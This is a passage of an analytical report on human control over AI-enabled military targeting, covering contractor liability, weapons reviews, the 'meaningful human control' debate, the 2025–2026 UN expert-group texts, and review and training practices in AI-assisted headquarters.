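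If the contract required the targeting program to flag old entries and a bug stopped it from doing so, the company would have trouble arguing that the military had authorised the bug. The company would have a much better defence if the military had told it to switch the alerts off. Many cases would fall between these two. For example, a contract might state how accurate a program must be but let the company choose the training images, and a court would then have to decide how much of the design was the government's.

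The ruling offers only limited help to the families of foreign victims. Hencely was an American suing over services on an American base, and he still has to prove his case. The workshop families would have to show that the company's fault caused the deaths even though an officer had approved the strike, and much of the evidence would be secret. The three dissenting judges warned that such lawsuits would expose combat decisions and sensitive documents to the courts.

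Congress could also restore broader protection by statute, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* quotes a contractors' lawyer who expects companies to ask the government to promise to cover their losses. If the government agreed, taxpayers would pay for the companies' mistakes, and the companies would have less reason to prevent them.

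### Must anyone review the software first?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine, before anybody uses it, whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, but fewer than 20 are known to carry out such reviews (Buchan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*). The United States reviews weapons as a matter of policy but denies that Article 36 binds states outside the treaty.

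Buchan argues that a program that recommends targets can be a "means of warfare" even though it isn't a weapon in the ordinary sense, because the term covers equipment with a direct impact on a force's ability to attack. On this view, Lavender needed a legal review even if people made every final decision, but software that only maps terrain would not need one. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so its policy would cover a targeting program only if the program were an integral part of a weapon. A program that serves a whole headquarters might not be.

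Trabucco and Larsen find no international consensus. They think the tests a force runs before buying software can deal with many of the same concerns, though they accept that the force may check compliance with the law of armed conflict less closely this way. This matters because, even if a test shows that 95% of a program's recommendations are correct, a lawyer still has to ask what officers must do to catch the other 5%.

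A UN group of experts may have unintentionally widened the duty to review new weapons under Article 36. In September 2026 it described an autonomous weapon as a set of weapons and technological components "operating together". EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) argues that this description could bring sensors and software in a targeting network under Article 36, because they might supply data to such a weapon.

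A review can set conditions as well as approve or forbid a system. Reviewers could, for example, ban strikes based on entries more than a year old unless somebody has checked a new image. That condition would have saved the workshop. But a review of the program alone might not have helped, because the program worked as designed and the fault was in the database. Buchan thinks states must repeat a review after a material change to the system or a change in their legal obligations, and an entry that slowly goes out of date is unlikely to count as either.

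### Is existing law enough?

*Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*, a Reuters report by Le Poidevin (2026), lists the United States and Russia among the states that say existing law is enough. The best argument for their view is that the duties to verify targets and limit harm apply whatever technology an attacker uses. An officer who uses a program to choose targets still has those duties, and a state remains responsible for its forces however they choose their targets. New rules might also become outdated quickly or forbid weapons that would have spared civilians.

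Human Rights Watch and many states think the law leaves accountability gaps. They point out that it places duties on people and states, not machines, and that criminal law requires a guilty mind, which nobody may have had. Command responsibility requires a guilty subordinate, and immunity blocks many civil claims. Each rule may be justified, but together they can leave a victim's family with nobody to prosecute or sue. These states wanted treaty negotiations, but in November 2026 they had to settle for a weaker mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026).

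SIPRI (2021), a peace research institute in Stockholm, found that states and experts disagree about how much human involvement the existing law of armed conflict requires. Two governments can therefore both say they accept current law while fielding very different weapons.

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller answers the charge that autonomous weapons create a special gap in accountability by arguing that people's mistakes can also go unpunished. If a human analyst had told the officer that the workshop was a depot, the officer would still have lacked criminal intent. *Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, a reply to Heller, disputes that such gaps are inevitable, whether the mistake is a person's or a machine's.

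The workshop case supports part of each side's argument. Existing law clearly required the officer to check, but it doesn't reliably punish carelessness, and that gap matters more when software lets a headquarters approve hundreds of targets a day. The law professor Jens David Ohlin has proposed a separate offence of recklessly committing an international crime, which could apply to the officer who understood the alert and ignored it. A treaty that covered only autonomous weapons would make no difference here, because a person approved the strike.

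## What counts as meaningful human control?

The officer who approved the strike on the workshop could have stopped it, but had little idea what the missile would hit. People who call for "meaningful human control" over weapons generally want to rule out that kind of approval, as well as robots that nobody supervises. The phrase comes from Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article on weapons reviews. In April 2013, the group's paper on British policy called for meaningful human control over individual attacks.

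Article 36 later explained that it had started from two premises. The first is that hardly anyone would accept a machine that applies force with no human control. The second is that people aren't really in control if they press a button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation. In 2016 Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, writing for the group, listed what control requires: predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for its users, a person who can act in time, and accountability. The list is sensible but includes no standard for how much of each is enough.

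### Tracking and tracing

The leading philosophical account is *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven. They build on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's work on what kind of control makes a person morally responsible.

Fischer imagines a learner driver who turns right in a car with dual controls while the instructor does nothing. If she had tried to turn left, the instructor would have taken over and turned right anyway. She couldn't have made the car go left, but she steered it and is responsible for the turn. Fischer and Ravizza conclude that responsibility depends on whether the action came from a process that responds to reasons and belongs to the person, not on whether the person could have changed the outcome.

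Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two conditions for meaningful human control. Tracking means that the system, which includes operators and procedures as well as the machine, responds to the human moral reasons relevant to the situation. Tracing means that the system's behaviour can be traced to at least one person who designed or used it and who can understand both what it does and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Neither condition requires anyone to approve each action.

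Suppose a loitering munition searches for enemy howitzers. When its software reports a match, it sends a small still picture to an operator, who has eight seconds to approve the dive. The relevant reasons include the value of destroying a howitzer, the danger to civilians and the duty to spare soldiers who surrender. One way to test whether the outcome tracks these reasons is to change a relevant fact and see whether the outcome changes.

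Testers show the operator 50 pictures of howitzers and 50 of combine harvesters that the software has mistaken for howitzers. The operator approves 48 dives on howitzers and 44 on harvesters, so the approvals barely depend on which of the two is in the picture. The pictures are also too coarse to show a white flag, so a surrender would make no difference. The system fails the tracking condition, although a person approved all 92 dives.

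It can also fail the tracing condition if nobody both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for what it does. Suppose the operator had two days of training and doesn't know that the software confuses harvesters with howitzers. The engineers know, but they think catching such mistakes is the operator's job. The commander assumes that the tests would have revealed any serious fault.

A version that needs no approval could do better. Suppose the commander has read the results of trials in which the munition reliably ignored harvesters. The commander sends it for 40 minutes over a group of howitzers that drones have watched since morning, with no farms nearby, and accepts responsibility for the attack. The commander would not have sent it if there had been farms nearby, so the system as a whole responds to the danger to civilians. Its behaviour can also be traced to someone who understands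 it.

But this version still can't recognise a surrender, and soldiers may try to surrender to it, as some in Ukraine have done with drones. The theory identifies this problem but doesn't specify how many relevant reasons a weapon may miss before people have lost control of it.

The theory also leaves open whose reasons should prevail. A commander may want to destroy the howitzers quickly, while the government wants to avoid any strike near a border. Because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven refer to moral reasons, a weapon that obeyed a commander who wanted to kill civilians would fail their test. Their account is less helpful when legitimate reasons conflict. The tracing condition may be too weak, because one well-informed engineer could satisfy it even if the commander knew almost nothing about the weapon.

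### Too vague, or too strict?

Critics have long complained that governments can all support meaningful human control because each gives it a different meaning. The law professor Rebecca Crootof wrote in 2016 that the phrase was popular partly because it was imprecise. Defenders can reply that "feasible" precautions and "excessive" harm are also vague, yet armed forces manage to train people to apply them. This is a fair reply, but those terms gained their content from decades of military practice and some court cases, which a new standard would initially lack.

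Hepworth and colleagues, who prefer "meaningful human command", object that meaningful human control ties people too closely to each action of a machine. The original demand for control over "individual attacks" partly supports their objection. However, an attack in the legal sense can include many shots, and the 2018 theory doesn't require that anyone be able to intervene while the weapon is in flight. A commander who sets clear limits for a well-understood weapon could satisfy that theory. Much of what Hepworth and colleagues want would therefore count as meaningful human control under it.

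In a 2015 primer, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre warned against holding autonomous weapons to a standard of control that existing weapons don't meet. A howitzer crew can't call back a shell, and often can't see who is standing where it will land. The comparison is useful, but unlike an autonomous weapon, a shell doesn't choose between military and civilian objects.

The philosopher Nathan Wood questions the demand for explainability that often accompanies the call for human control. In *Explainable AI in the Military Domain* (2024), Wood argues that explainability is irrelevant to many autonomous weapons, which contain no AI, and easy to achieve for most of the others, whose AI is fairly simple. For the remaining opaque systems, Wood thinks explanations mainly help designers and the people who fix faults. Users benefit much less, and explanations may even make them overconfident. Wood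 considers good teamwork between people and machines more important than explainability.

This is a strong objection to versions of tracing that expect an operator to follow the software's internal reasoning. Defenders of tracing can accept most of it, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask for an understanding of what a system can do and what effects it may have. An operator can learn that from trials and practice, much as a handler gets to know a dog. But it is hard for anyone to judge where the trial results stop applying without knowing what the software relies on. Explanations of the software can therefore matter for control even if the operator never sees them.

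### The American alternative

The United States has not adopted the phrase "meaningful human control". Pentagon Directive 3000.09 instead requires designs that leave the people who command and operate a weapon "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the American delegation explained why it preferred "judgment" to "control". It argued that an operator could control every aspect of a weapon and still exercise almost no judgment if they approved each recommended strike by reflex. It also argued that automation could help people carry out their judgment, for example by guiding a missile to the target they had chosen.

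That is very close to Article 36's second premise, so part of the dispute is about words. The more important difference is between "appropriate" and "meaningful." American officials say the appropriate level varies with the weapon, the setting and even the function, and the Pentagon decides what is appropriate for its own weapons. Varying the level can be reasonable, since a ship's defensive gun and a munition that searches for vehicles near a town need different supervision, but "appropriate" sets no minimum. "Meaningful" implies that some arrangements give people too little control, although states haven't agreed on which ones.

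### The draft of December 2025

States discuss the phrase "meaningful human control" under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 members. Its Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) works by consensus, so a single government can block a text. The group's drafts used a compromise term, "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on Autonomous Weapons Digs into Details* (2025) reports that delegations were still debating what the term meant in September 2025. At the same session, 42 states declared that they were ready to move towards negotiations based on the draft.

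The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, made such judgement and control necessary for complying with international law. It then listed measures that states "should" take:

- People responsible for a weapon should be able to anticipate and control its effects adequately, including by limiting the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
- The system should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, including through machine learning during use.
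- People should be able to deactivate the weapon in time, "and/or" it should have a mechanism for destroying, deactivating or neutralising itself.

The draft also called for a responsible chain of command, in which a person assesses the legal obligations. A separate provision held that "responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines".

For the howitzer munition, the limits might be howitzers only, 40 minutes, 25 square kilometres and two engagements. Fewer things can change in 40 minutes than in six hours, which helps keep the weapon's behaviour in line with the commander's reasons. If the software mistakes harvesters for howitzers, the engagement limit means the munition can hit at most two of them. Without the rule on mission parameters, a munition that found no howitzers might start looking for trucks, and the commander's understanding of the original task would no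 longer cover what it did.

None of these measures required a person to approve each shot, so the charge of close handling doesn't apply to the draft. Because the deactivation provision said "and/or", a munition with a self-destruct timer could satisfy it even if nobody could call off an attack.

### What survived in September 2026

By July 2026 the draft had lost a provision that would have restricted autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argued for restoring it in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). It gave the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers temporarily. A weapon sent to destroy the bus might arrive after it has gone back to carrying only civilians, whereas a tank is much less likely to become civilian while the weapon is in flight.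 The ICRC also wanted to ban autonomous weapons that target people, but it still considered the draft good enough to start treaty negotiations.

The UN expert group on emerging technologies held the final session of its three-year mandate from 31 August to 4 September. On 3 September its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, removed a paragraph on making and transferring unlawful weapons. According to an automatic transcript of the meeting (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026), he did so because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" could have weakened duties that states already have.

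The group adopted its report the next day. A week later, delegations described its contents at a meeting to prepare for the Review Conference. Their statements appear in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another automatic transcript. The table compares their accounts with the December draft.

| Provision in the December 2025 draft | Adopted report, according to delegations |
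|---|---|
| Limits on targets, duration, area and number of engagements | Not confirmed |
| No significant change of mission parameters without a person | Dropped, according to Norway and France |
| Timely deactivation or self-destruction | Not confirmed |
| Responsibility and accountability cannot pass to machines | Kept, according to the ICRC |
| Human judgement and control needed to comply with the law | Kept in different words, as "control and human judgment" |
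| Ban on use if effects can't be anticipated and limited | Dropped, according to Brazil and the ICRC |
| Legal review after major modifications | Dropped, according to Ireland and France |

The statements don't show whether the report kept the limits on an attack and the provision on deactivation. Norway said the report contained some basic measures for keeping people in control, but Norway did not list them all. The ICRC said the report mostly recalled general principles of law and lacked the specific guidance that developers and users need. If both accounts are right, any remaining limits are probably less detailed than they were in December.

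The rule on mission parameters seems to have been dropped just before the text was adopted. A United Nations transcript from 4 September shows that, hours before the adoption, Turkey put on record its understanding that the rule would still let a weapon act autonomously within parameters a person had authorised. By the following week, Norway had listed human authorisation of major changes among the measures missing from the final text. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced important changes at the last minute.

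Dropping this rule affects control more than its wording suggests. A commander who has read the trial results can accept responsibility for a search for howitzers. But if the weapon can then change its own task, the commander has accepted responsibility without knowing what task it will carry out.

The new wording may matter as well. "Human judgement and control" means that both must be human, whereas in "control and human judgment" the word "human" applies only to the judgement, which could give states more room to rely on technical controls. Italy described people as exercising the control and judgement "directly or indirectly". Turkey added that the text shouldn't require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use.

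### Which weapons the report covers

The adopted report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator, resulting in loss of life. Aurel Sari, a legal scholar at the University of Exeter, argues on EJIL: Talk! that this description leaves important questions open. Earlier drafts covered only components that were "functionally integrated" with a weapon. That wording would have excluded a military weather station, because a missile battery can fire without the station's data. Under the new wording, the station might be part of the system.

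The chair thought the two versions meant the same thing. Sari doubts this, because one sensor in a network may find the target in the morning and a different one in the afternoon, so nobody could list in advance everything that makes up the weapon system. That would also make tracing harder, since a commander would have to understand a system whose parts keep changing.

Sari also points out that the word "capable" widens the description. Before the adoption, the chair recorded that a system is judged by what it can do, whatever its designers intended. On that reading, the howitzer munition would be an autonomous weapon if it could dive without approval, even if its operators always used the approval step. The description would therefore cover some weapons that armed forces operate as semi-autonomous.

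The chair also explained when a person has selected a "specific group of targets". As in the Pentagon's directive, the people planning or carrying out the attack must have identified a particular group themselves. If they choose only a category, such as howitzers, and the system picks the individual targets, the system still counts as autonomous. Like the directive, this explanation doesn't settle the case of the scattered tank formation.

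### Two more years

According to Jurist, states at the CCW's Review Conference in November 2026 gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument, and put off deciding whether it would be legally binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the watered-down result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

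The United States praised the September report for explaining how control and human judgement help forces comply with the law. It wanted further expert work on how existing rules apply and, according to Jurist, favoured voluntary norms in November. Russia also accepted that human control is important, but wanted each state to choose the forms and methods of that control. Both governments therefore support human control in principle but oppose new binding rules on it.

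Peru, whose ambassador chaired the committee responsible for autonomous weapons, took a middle position. It saw the September report as a foundation for further work and wanted more specific provisions on which systems to ban and which to regulate. But it wanted a mandate that could win broad support, and considered the disagreements a reason to keep talking.

European states differed mostly over how hard to push for a binding protocol. Austria, Belgium and Ireland led the campaign for one with Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. Norway also wanted negotiations, aimed at both a treaty and practical guidelines, and Switzerland was open to a similar mixture. France could support a negotiating mandate but acknowledged that others might not. Britain stressed expert work and a mandate with broad support.

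The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate a treaty immediately, and again called for rules that preserve "meaningful human control". Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) had argued in September that the report was a sufficient basis for negotiations despite its gaps. The coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

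Singapore made the best case for patience at the September meeting, when it argued that a treaty would hardly be effective without the states that have the most advanced weapons. Supporters of a treaty can point to the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, which reduced the trade in mines although the United States, Russia and China never joined. But mines are easier to recognise than a software setting that removes an approval step, and outsiders can find mines in the ground.

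### Washington and Beijing

In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment covers only that rare decision, not the use of conventional weapons, and it doesn't specify how much a leader may rely on software. A president who has ten minutes to respond to a computer's missile warning could have as little independent information as the operator with eight seconds.

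The 2026 statements are broader but less definite. After Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Voice of America reported that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described an agreement that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement. As Bessent described it, the agreement would require only involvement, so the operator who approved dives on 44 harvesters would have met it by approving each one.

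## How is control kept in an AI-enabled headquarters?

An operator can reliably reject a harvester proposed as a target only with a clear image, enough time and some knowledge of the software's faults. In a headquarters, the operator depends on other people to provide these in advance: testers, database managers, planners and whoever decides how many targets the staff must get through in a day.

*Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, describes three kinds of control over a weapon. People can control its parameters, such as the types of target it may attack, and its environment, for example by using it only in certain areas. They can also control it through human-machine interaction, by watching it and stepping in. The classification comes from a 2020 report by SIPRI and the Red Cross. Puscas treats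 interaction partly as a backup for when the other controls fail or the plan no longer fits events.

These kinds of control also suit software that only recommends targets. Staff can decide what it may recommend and in which districts, and how officers review the results. But reviewing a recommendation doesn't guarantee control over it. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) therefore extends the standard of meaningful human control to decision-support systems.

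One proposal adapts a Red Cross position on autonomous weapons to headquarters software. Under it, officers must be able to judge whether the software's interpretation of the evidence is correct, weigh its recommendations carefully, estimate the effects of acting on them, and filter out any they don't accept.

### Before use

Testing prevents a force from fielding software that doesn't work where the force will fight. It can take months, but it adds no delay in battle. The US directive on autonomous weapons requires rigorous checks of hardware and software and realistic trials, according to *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020). The directive doesn't cover programs that only recommend targets, so someone has to impose a similar requirement on them.

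A test result can also stop being valid even if nobody changes the system. In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, a paper from Britain's defence laboratory, Boardman and McNeish advise testers to reassess a system when it joins a larger network. For example, a program that did well on sharp drone video may do badly once it is connected to blurry satellite images.

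Data checks catch errors that software passes on even when it works correctly, such as the outdated entry for the school in Minab. A headquarters can block any target that nobody has compared with a recent image. A block is stronger than an alert, which commanders reportedly bypassed before the Minab strike, but it causes more delay. Before a campaign, ten analysts working eight hours a day could check 1,000 targets in just over six days if each target took half an hour. Somebody would still have to look for changes shortly before each strike.

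Limits on area, time and target type keep attacks within the conditions the commander considered. They stop a fault from spreading to other districts or kinds of target, but they also cause missed opportunities. For example, if a rocket launcher drives a kilometre outside the area, the system cannot attack it until someone extends the boundary.

A headquarters could also limit how many targets the software recommends. If 20 reviewers need 15 minutes for each target, they can handle 80 an hour. Capping the software at 80 an hour would prevent a backlog that reviewers would hurry to clear.

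### Writing the commander's decisions down

Some systems act too fast for anyone to review, and others do so little for so long that people stop paying attention. Devitt proposes an "advance control directive" for both, modelled on patients' advance care directives.

A team that includes the commander, lawyers, engineers and simulation experts would work through possible situations before the operation. It would slow down simulations of fast systems, such as an automatic cyber defence, so that people could examine each decision, and speed up those of an undersea drone on a long, uneventful patrol. The team would then write down which missions the system may carry out, in what conditions, with what goals and risks, who is responsible for each function, and what records the system must keep.

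During the operation, the system would compare what its sensors detect with the scenarios in the directive and carry out the actions the directive allows. Once it regained contact, it would send its records to the commander. The directive limits a machine to choices that people have made. It requires many hours of planning, all before the operation.

Devitt acknowledges a wealth of evidence that advance care directives, the medical precedent, often have no link to the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition and choices change in ways that are hard to plan for. Devitt answers that designers can restrict a machine to a few functions, and that it won't change its mind about the agreement. That makes the machine more likely to follow the agreement, but it doesn't help planners foresee more situations, and an enemy will look for the ones they missed.

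Devitt also points out that a patient's directive is invalid if the patient signed it based on misleading or insufficient information. Similarly, a commander who hasn't seen the warnings in a test report hasn't properly authorised what the weapon does. The paper offers only a method, and leaves the legal requirements and risk assessment to whoever writes each directive.

In Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* (2026), Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University propose building the commander's intent into the software, an approach they call Synthesized Command and Control, or SYNTHComm. They argue that a person who approves only the final strike comes in too late, after algorithms have positioned forces and ranked the targets. This is a good objection to relying on approval alone, because an officer who sees only the software's top five targets can't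 choose the sixth.

SYNTHComm would translate intent into constraints and weights that apply to everything the software does. Its mathematics is adapted from signal processing. A(f) represents the system's behaviour, separated into parts by how quickly they change. The slow parts include the commander's intent and policy limits, and the fast parts include reactions to a sudden opportunity. A weighting function, W(f), strengthens or weakens each part, like an equaliser on a stereo. The result, S(f), is what the system does in practice.

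If the weights are applied by multiplication, a weight of 1 leaves the commander's priorities unchanged, and a weight of 0.2 cuts the score of a fleeting target near a town to a fifth. A high enough score may still outweigh everything else after that cut, so protecting a hospital requires a constraint that no score can override.

The article doesn't explain how engineers would measure the "frequency" of a decision or work out weights from an order. It also uses S(f) to mean the system's behaviour in the text but supervisory constraints in the diagram. It reports no test, so for now the formula is more of an analogy than a design.

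It is also unclear how much human approval would remain. In an earlier version, Annett and Giordano gave software more latitude in gathering and classifying information but required immediate human approval for designating and engaging targets. The 2026 article calls the standard answer, final human approval, "as obvious as it is wrong". The two versions are compatible if the built-in limits supplement human approval. If the limits replace it, a mistake in one weight could affect thousands of decisions before anyone notices.

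### How much time does a reviewer have?

A nuclear missile typically takes less than 30 minutes from launch to impact, and supporters of AI in early-warning systems hope that faster detection would give leaders more of that time to decide. Amoroso and colleagues doubt it, because leaders would have to check the alarm. Good average performance doesn't show whether a particular alarm is real, and AI can make mistakes that a person would easily avoid. Opaque software also makes it harder to find out why the alarm went off. If the software detects a launch five minutes sooner but its alarm takes seven minutes longer to verify, leaders have two minutes less to decide.

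In a targeting headquarters, the time pressure may come from superiors instead. Amoroso and colleagues call this "induced" scarcity of time. Their example comes from unnamed Israeli officers whom +972 Magazine interviewed about AI targeting in Gaza. The officers said that automation had raised output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day, and that superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. One compared the work to a factory. If that account is right, telling reviewers to be more careful would have done little good, because they didn't set the pace.

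Such pressure can reduce the time reviewers spend on each target. With 1,000 targets in a day, 20 reviewers working 12 hours have 14.4 minutes for each target, but two reviewers have only 1.4 minutes. Officers described spending 20 seconds on each of Lavender's names. At that rate, one person could review all 1,000 targets in 5.6 hours, so a headquarters that measured only output would conclude that it needed just one of the 20 reviewers.

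Now suppose that 100 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong. If reviewers catch 30% of the errors, 70 pass, but if they catch 80%, only 20 do. Careful reviewers will also reject some good targets. If they wrongly reject 5% of the 900 correct recommendations, the force loses 45 targets, at least until someone looks again. When commanders set the number of reviewers, they decide by default whether avoiding 50 wrongful strikes is worth that loss.

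### What the reviewer can see and do

Boardman and McNeish explain that a NATO team developed six dimensions of human control, of which time is only one. The person also needs freedom to choose among courses of action, the means to change what the system does, an understanding of the situation, an understanding of the system, and the ability to predict the system's behaviour. All six are matters of degree. An officer with 14.4 minutes may still have little control if the screen shows only the software's own label and score.

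A better screen would show the image, the date of each source and any evidence against the label. This would help officers notice why a target might be wrong before they approve it, and might take a minute or two to read. Amoroso and colleagues warn about anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to the first answer they see, so the screen could have the officer describe the picture before it shows the software's answer. Amoroso and colleagues also want software to slow people down when the stakes are high.

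Showing more isn't always better. Puscas warns that dashboards meant to explain an AI add complexity of their own, which can weaken control.

An independent source protects against a mistake that would otherwise mislead both the software and the reviewer. Sources are independent only if their information has different origins, so a map, a database entry and a target folder that all copy the same 2013 survey count as one source. Getting a new image may take ten minutes, or several hours if no drone or satellite is in position. In the case of the Chinese ship, officials stopped the boarding because they went back to the original intelligence.

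A second reviewer can catch errors the first missed. If each independently catches 80% of errors, then of 100 wrong recommendations, 20 pass the first review and 4 pass the second. But if the same 20 people have to review every target twice, each review gets only 7.2 minutes. If rushing means each reviewer catches only 55% of errors, about 20 still pass both reviews, which is no better than one review at the slower pace. The benefit also shrinks if the second reviewer sees the first one's approval and trusts it, or relies on the same incorrect entry.

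Being able to pause the system's recommendations prevents one fault from causing many attacks. If an officer finds that a software update has caused the system to label three water tanks as fuel depots, halting every recommendation made with that update is safer than deleting only those three. A pause can slow operations more than the other measures, because it delays correct recommendations along with wrong ones.

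Officers may also be afraid to override a system. Amoroso and colleagues note that someone who does so wrongly can expect personal blame, whereas someone who wrongly follows the system can blame the machine. They want armed forces to define who is responsible for what along the chain of command. For example, an order could state who may pause the software and how soon a senior officer must decide whether to resume it.

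### After the strike

Logs let a headquarters keep track of how it reached a decision. They take almost no time during an attack if software keeps them automatically. Each log should record the approval, how long the reviewer spent and which evidence they opened. Otherwise, an approval given after 20 seconds looks the same as one given after 14 minutes.

Damage assessment reveals errors that everybody missed. In the example with the 80% catch rate, reviewers know about the 80 recommendations they rejected but not about the 20 that got through. Finding those 20 can take weeks and uses drones and analysts that are also needed to find new targets. To limit the work, a headquarters could investigate a random sample of strikes along with every credible report of civilian harm. Investigating only the reports would miss strikes where survivors had no way to contact anyone.

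Whoever finds a false entry has to correct it in the main database so that the same mistake doesn't cause another strike, then look for other entries from the same source. This takes analysts away from work on the next day's targets. Boardman and McNeish also call for reviews of serious incidents and for a culture in which people report mistakes and losses of control. In a coalition, NATO may write the mandate while each country reviews its own operations, so the lessons from one country's review may not reach the others.

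### Does checking lose to a faster enemy?

An enemy who skips these checks may shoot first. *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, a paper from the European think tank cep, argues that Western reforms based on meaningful human control are strategically defensible only alongside other measures. It also calls for commitments that other countries can verify. Engineers may feel the same pressure for speed when they design the software. The summary of a symposium organised by NATO's Science and Technology Organization raises the possibility that human factors will become "the first victim of speed (again)".

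Review is too slow for some targets. If a rocket launcher moves after 20 minutes, a 14.4-minute review followed by an eight-minute missile flight will take too long. Boardman and McNeish accept that live supervision is sometimes impossible, and control then has to come mostly from decisions made beforehand. This is the best argument for advance directives and built-in limits, despite their weaknesses.

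Some targets, such as bridges, do not move, and planners prepare many strikes in advance. Staff can do most of the checking for these strikes before the fighting starts.

They can also match the review to the risk. Suppose 700 of the 1,000 targets are radars and vehicles in open desert and 300 are buildings near homes. Spending five minutes on each of the 700 and 36 minutes on each of the 300 would take about 238 hours, just within the 240 that 20 reviewers have. But the people sorting the targets need information from outside the target entry, because a wrong entry can make a dangerous strike look routine, as happened at Minab.

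Skipping the checks also wastes weapons. A missile that hits a workshop can't be used against a launcher, and in the example above, raising the catch rate from 30% to 80% saves at least 50 missiles. This reply is weakest in a war between evenly matched forces whose most important targets keep moving. A commander in such a war may have to choose between accepting more mistakes and letting launchers escape to fire again.

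### Which measures have been tested?

NATO STO's *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems* (2025, released 14 January 2026) is the widest collection of methods for keeping control. It classifies control by when people exercise it (beforehand or in real time), who exercises it (one person or several) and whether it is direct or indirect. For example, an officer who calls off a dive has direct control in real time, while planners who agree on a search area the day before share control beforehand.

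The NATO report offers 17 potential methods for keeping human control. According to Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI*, they range from design guidelines to ways of measuring situational awareness and training for organisations. A "holistic bowtie model" shows how methods for individuals, systems, organisations and society affect one another. GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* (2026) says the research group wants control to be considered throughout a system's life. The group doesn't think any single solution will work everywhere, and it hopes its methods will lead to further research on practical ones. The 17 methods are therefore candidates for testing.

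Forces already test weapons, keep records and assess damage, but that doesn't show how many mistakes these practices prevent in a headquarters that uses AI. Experiments on explanations and confidence scores, mostly outside the military, have given mixed results. The military has added checks for inconsistent intelligence to Maven but hasn't published how many errors they catch. Advance control directives, SYNTHComm, and the extended standard of Amoroso and colleagues are still proposals.

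The US Army has experimented with generative AI in planning and command exercises for several years, yet Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, call its impact on human thinking and decisions "unexplored". The NATO symposium also asked for robust ways to measure meaningful human control.

A headquarters could measure part of its control over an AI system by testing how often reviewers catch bad recommendations. In an exercise, organisers could add 50 recommendations they know are wrong to the reviewers' list without identifying them. If the reviewers caught 40, their true catch rate for errors of that kind would probably be between 67% and 89%. At 14.4 minutes each, the extra recommendations would take 12 hours to review, or one person's shift. Repeating the exercise with a second reviewer, a different screen or half the time would show how each change affects the number of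 errors caught and the time taken.

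## How are commanders and crews trained for this?

Planting bad recommendations among real ones can measure how well reviewers catch errors, but reviewers also need a way to learn that skill. Ordinary work gives them little practice when the software is good. If a program is wrong once in 200 recommendations and an officer reviews 30 a day, the officer has a 47% chance of seeing no mistakes during a five-day exercise.

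### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why this problem grows as machines improve. The paper is mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people the rest, which is usually watching the machine and taking over when it can't handle a situation. Taking over requires more skill than normal operation because something has already gone wrong, but the operator has had less practice.

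Manual skill fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a novice overshoots and corrects. After years of monitoring, the experienced operator may control the process like a novice again, and may be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault or from their own clumsy correction.

Knowledge fades too, and people acquire it by trying things and seeing what happens. Operators also need a picture of what the system is doing now. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A supervisor with six munitions in the air and four seconds to stop one has no time to build that picture.

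Monitoring is no easier. After about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display on which little happens. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

The first supervisors of an automated system can draw on skills from when they did the work themselves, but their successors can't. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. Before 2003, the US Army instead invested less in training its Patriot crews.

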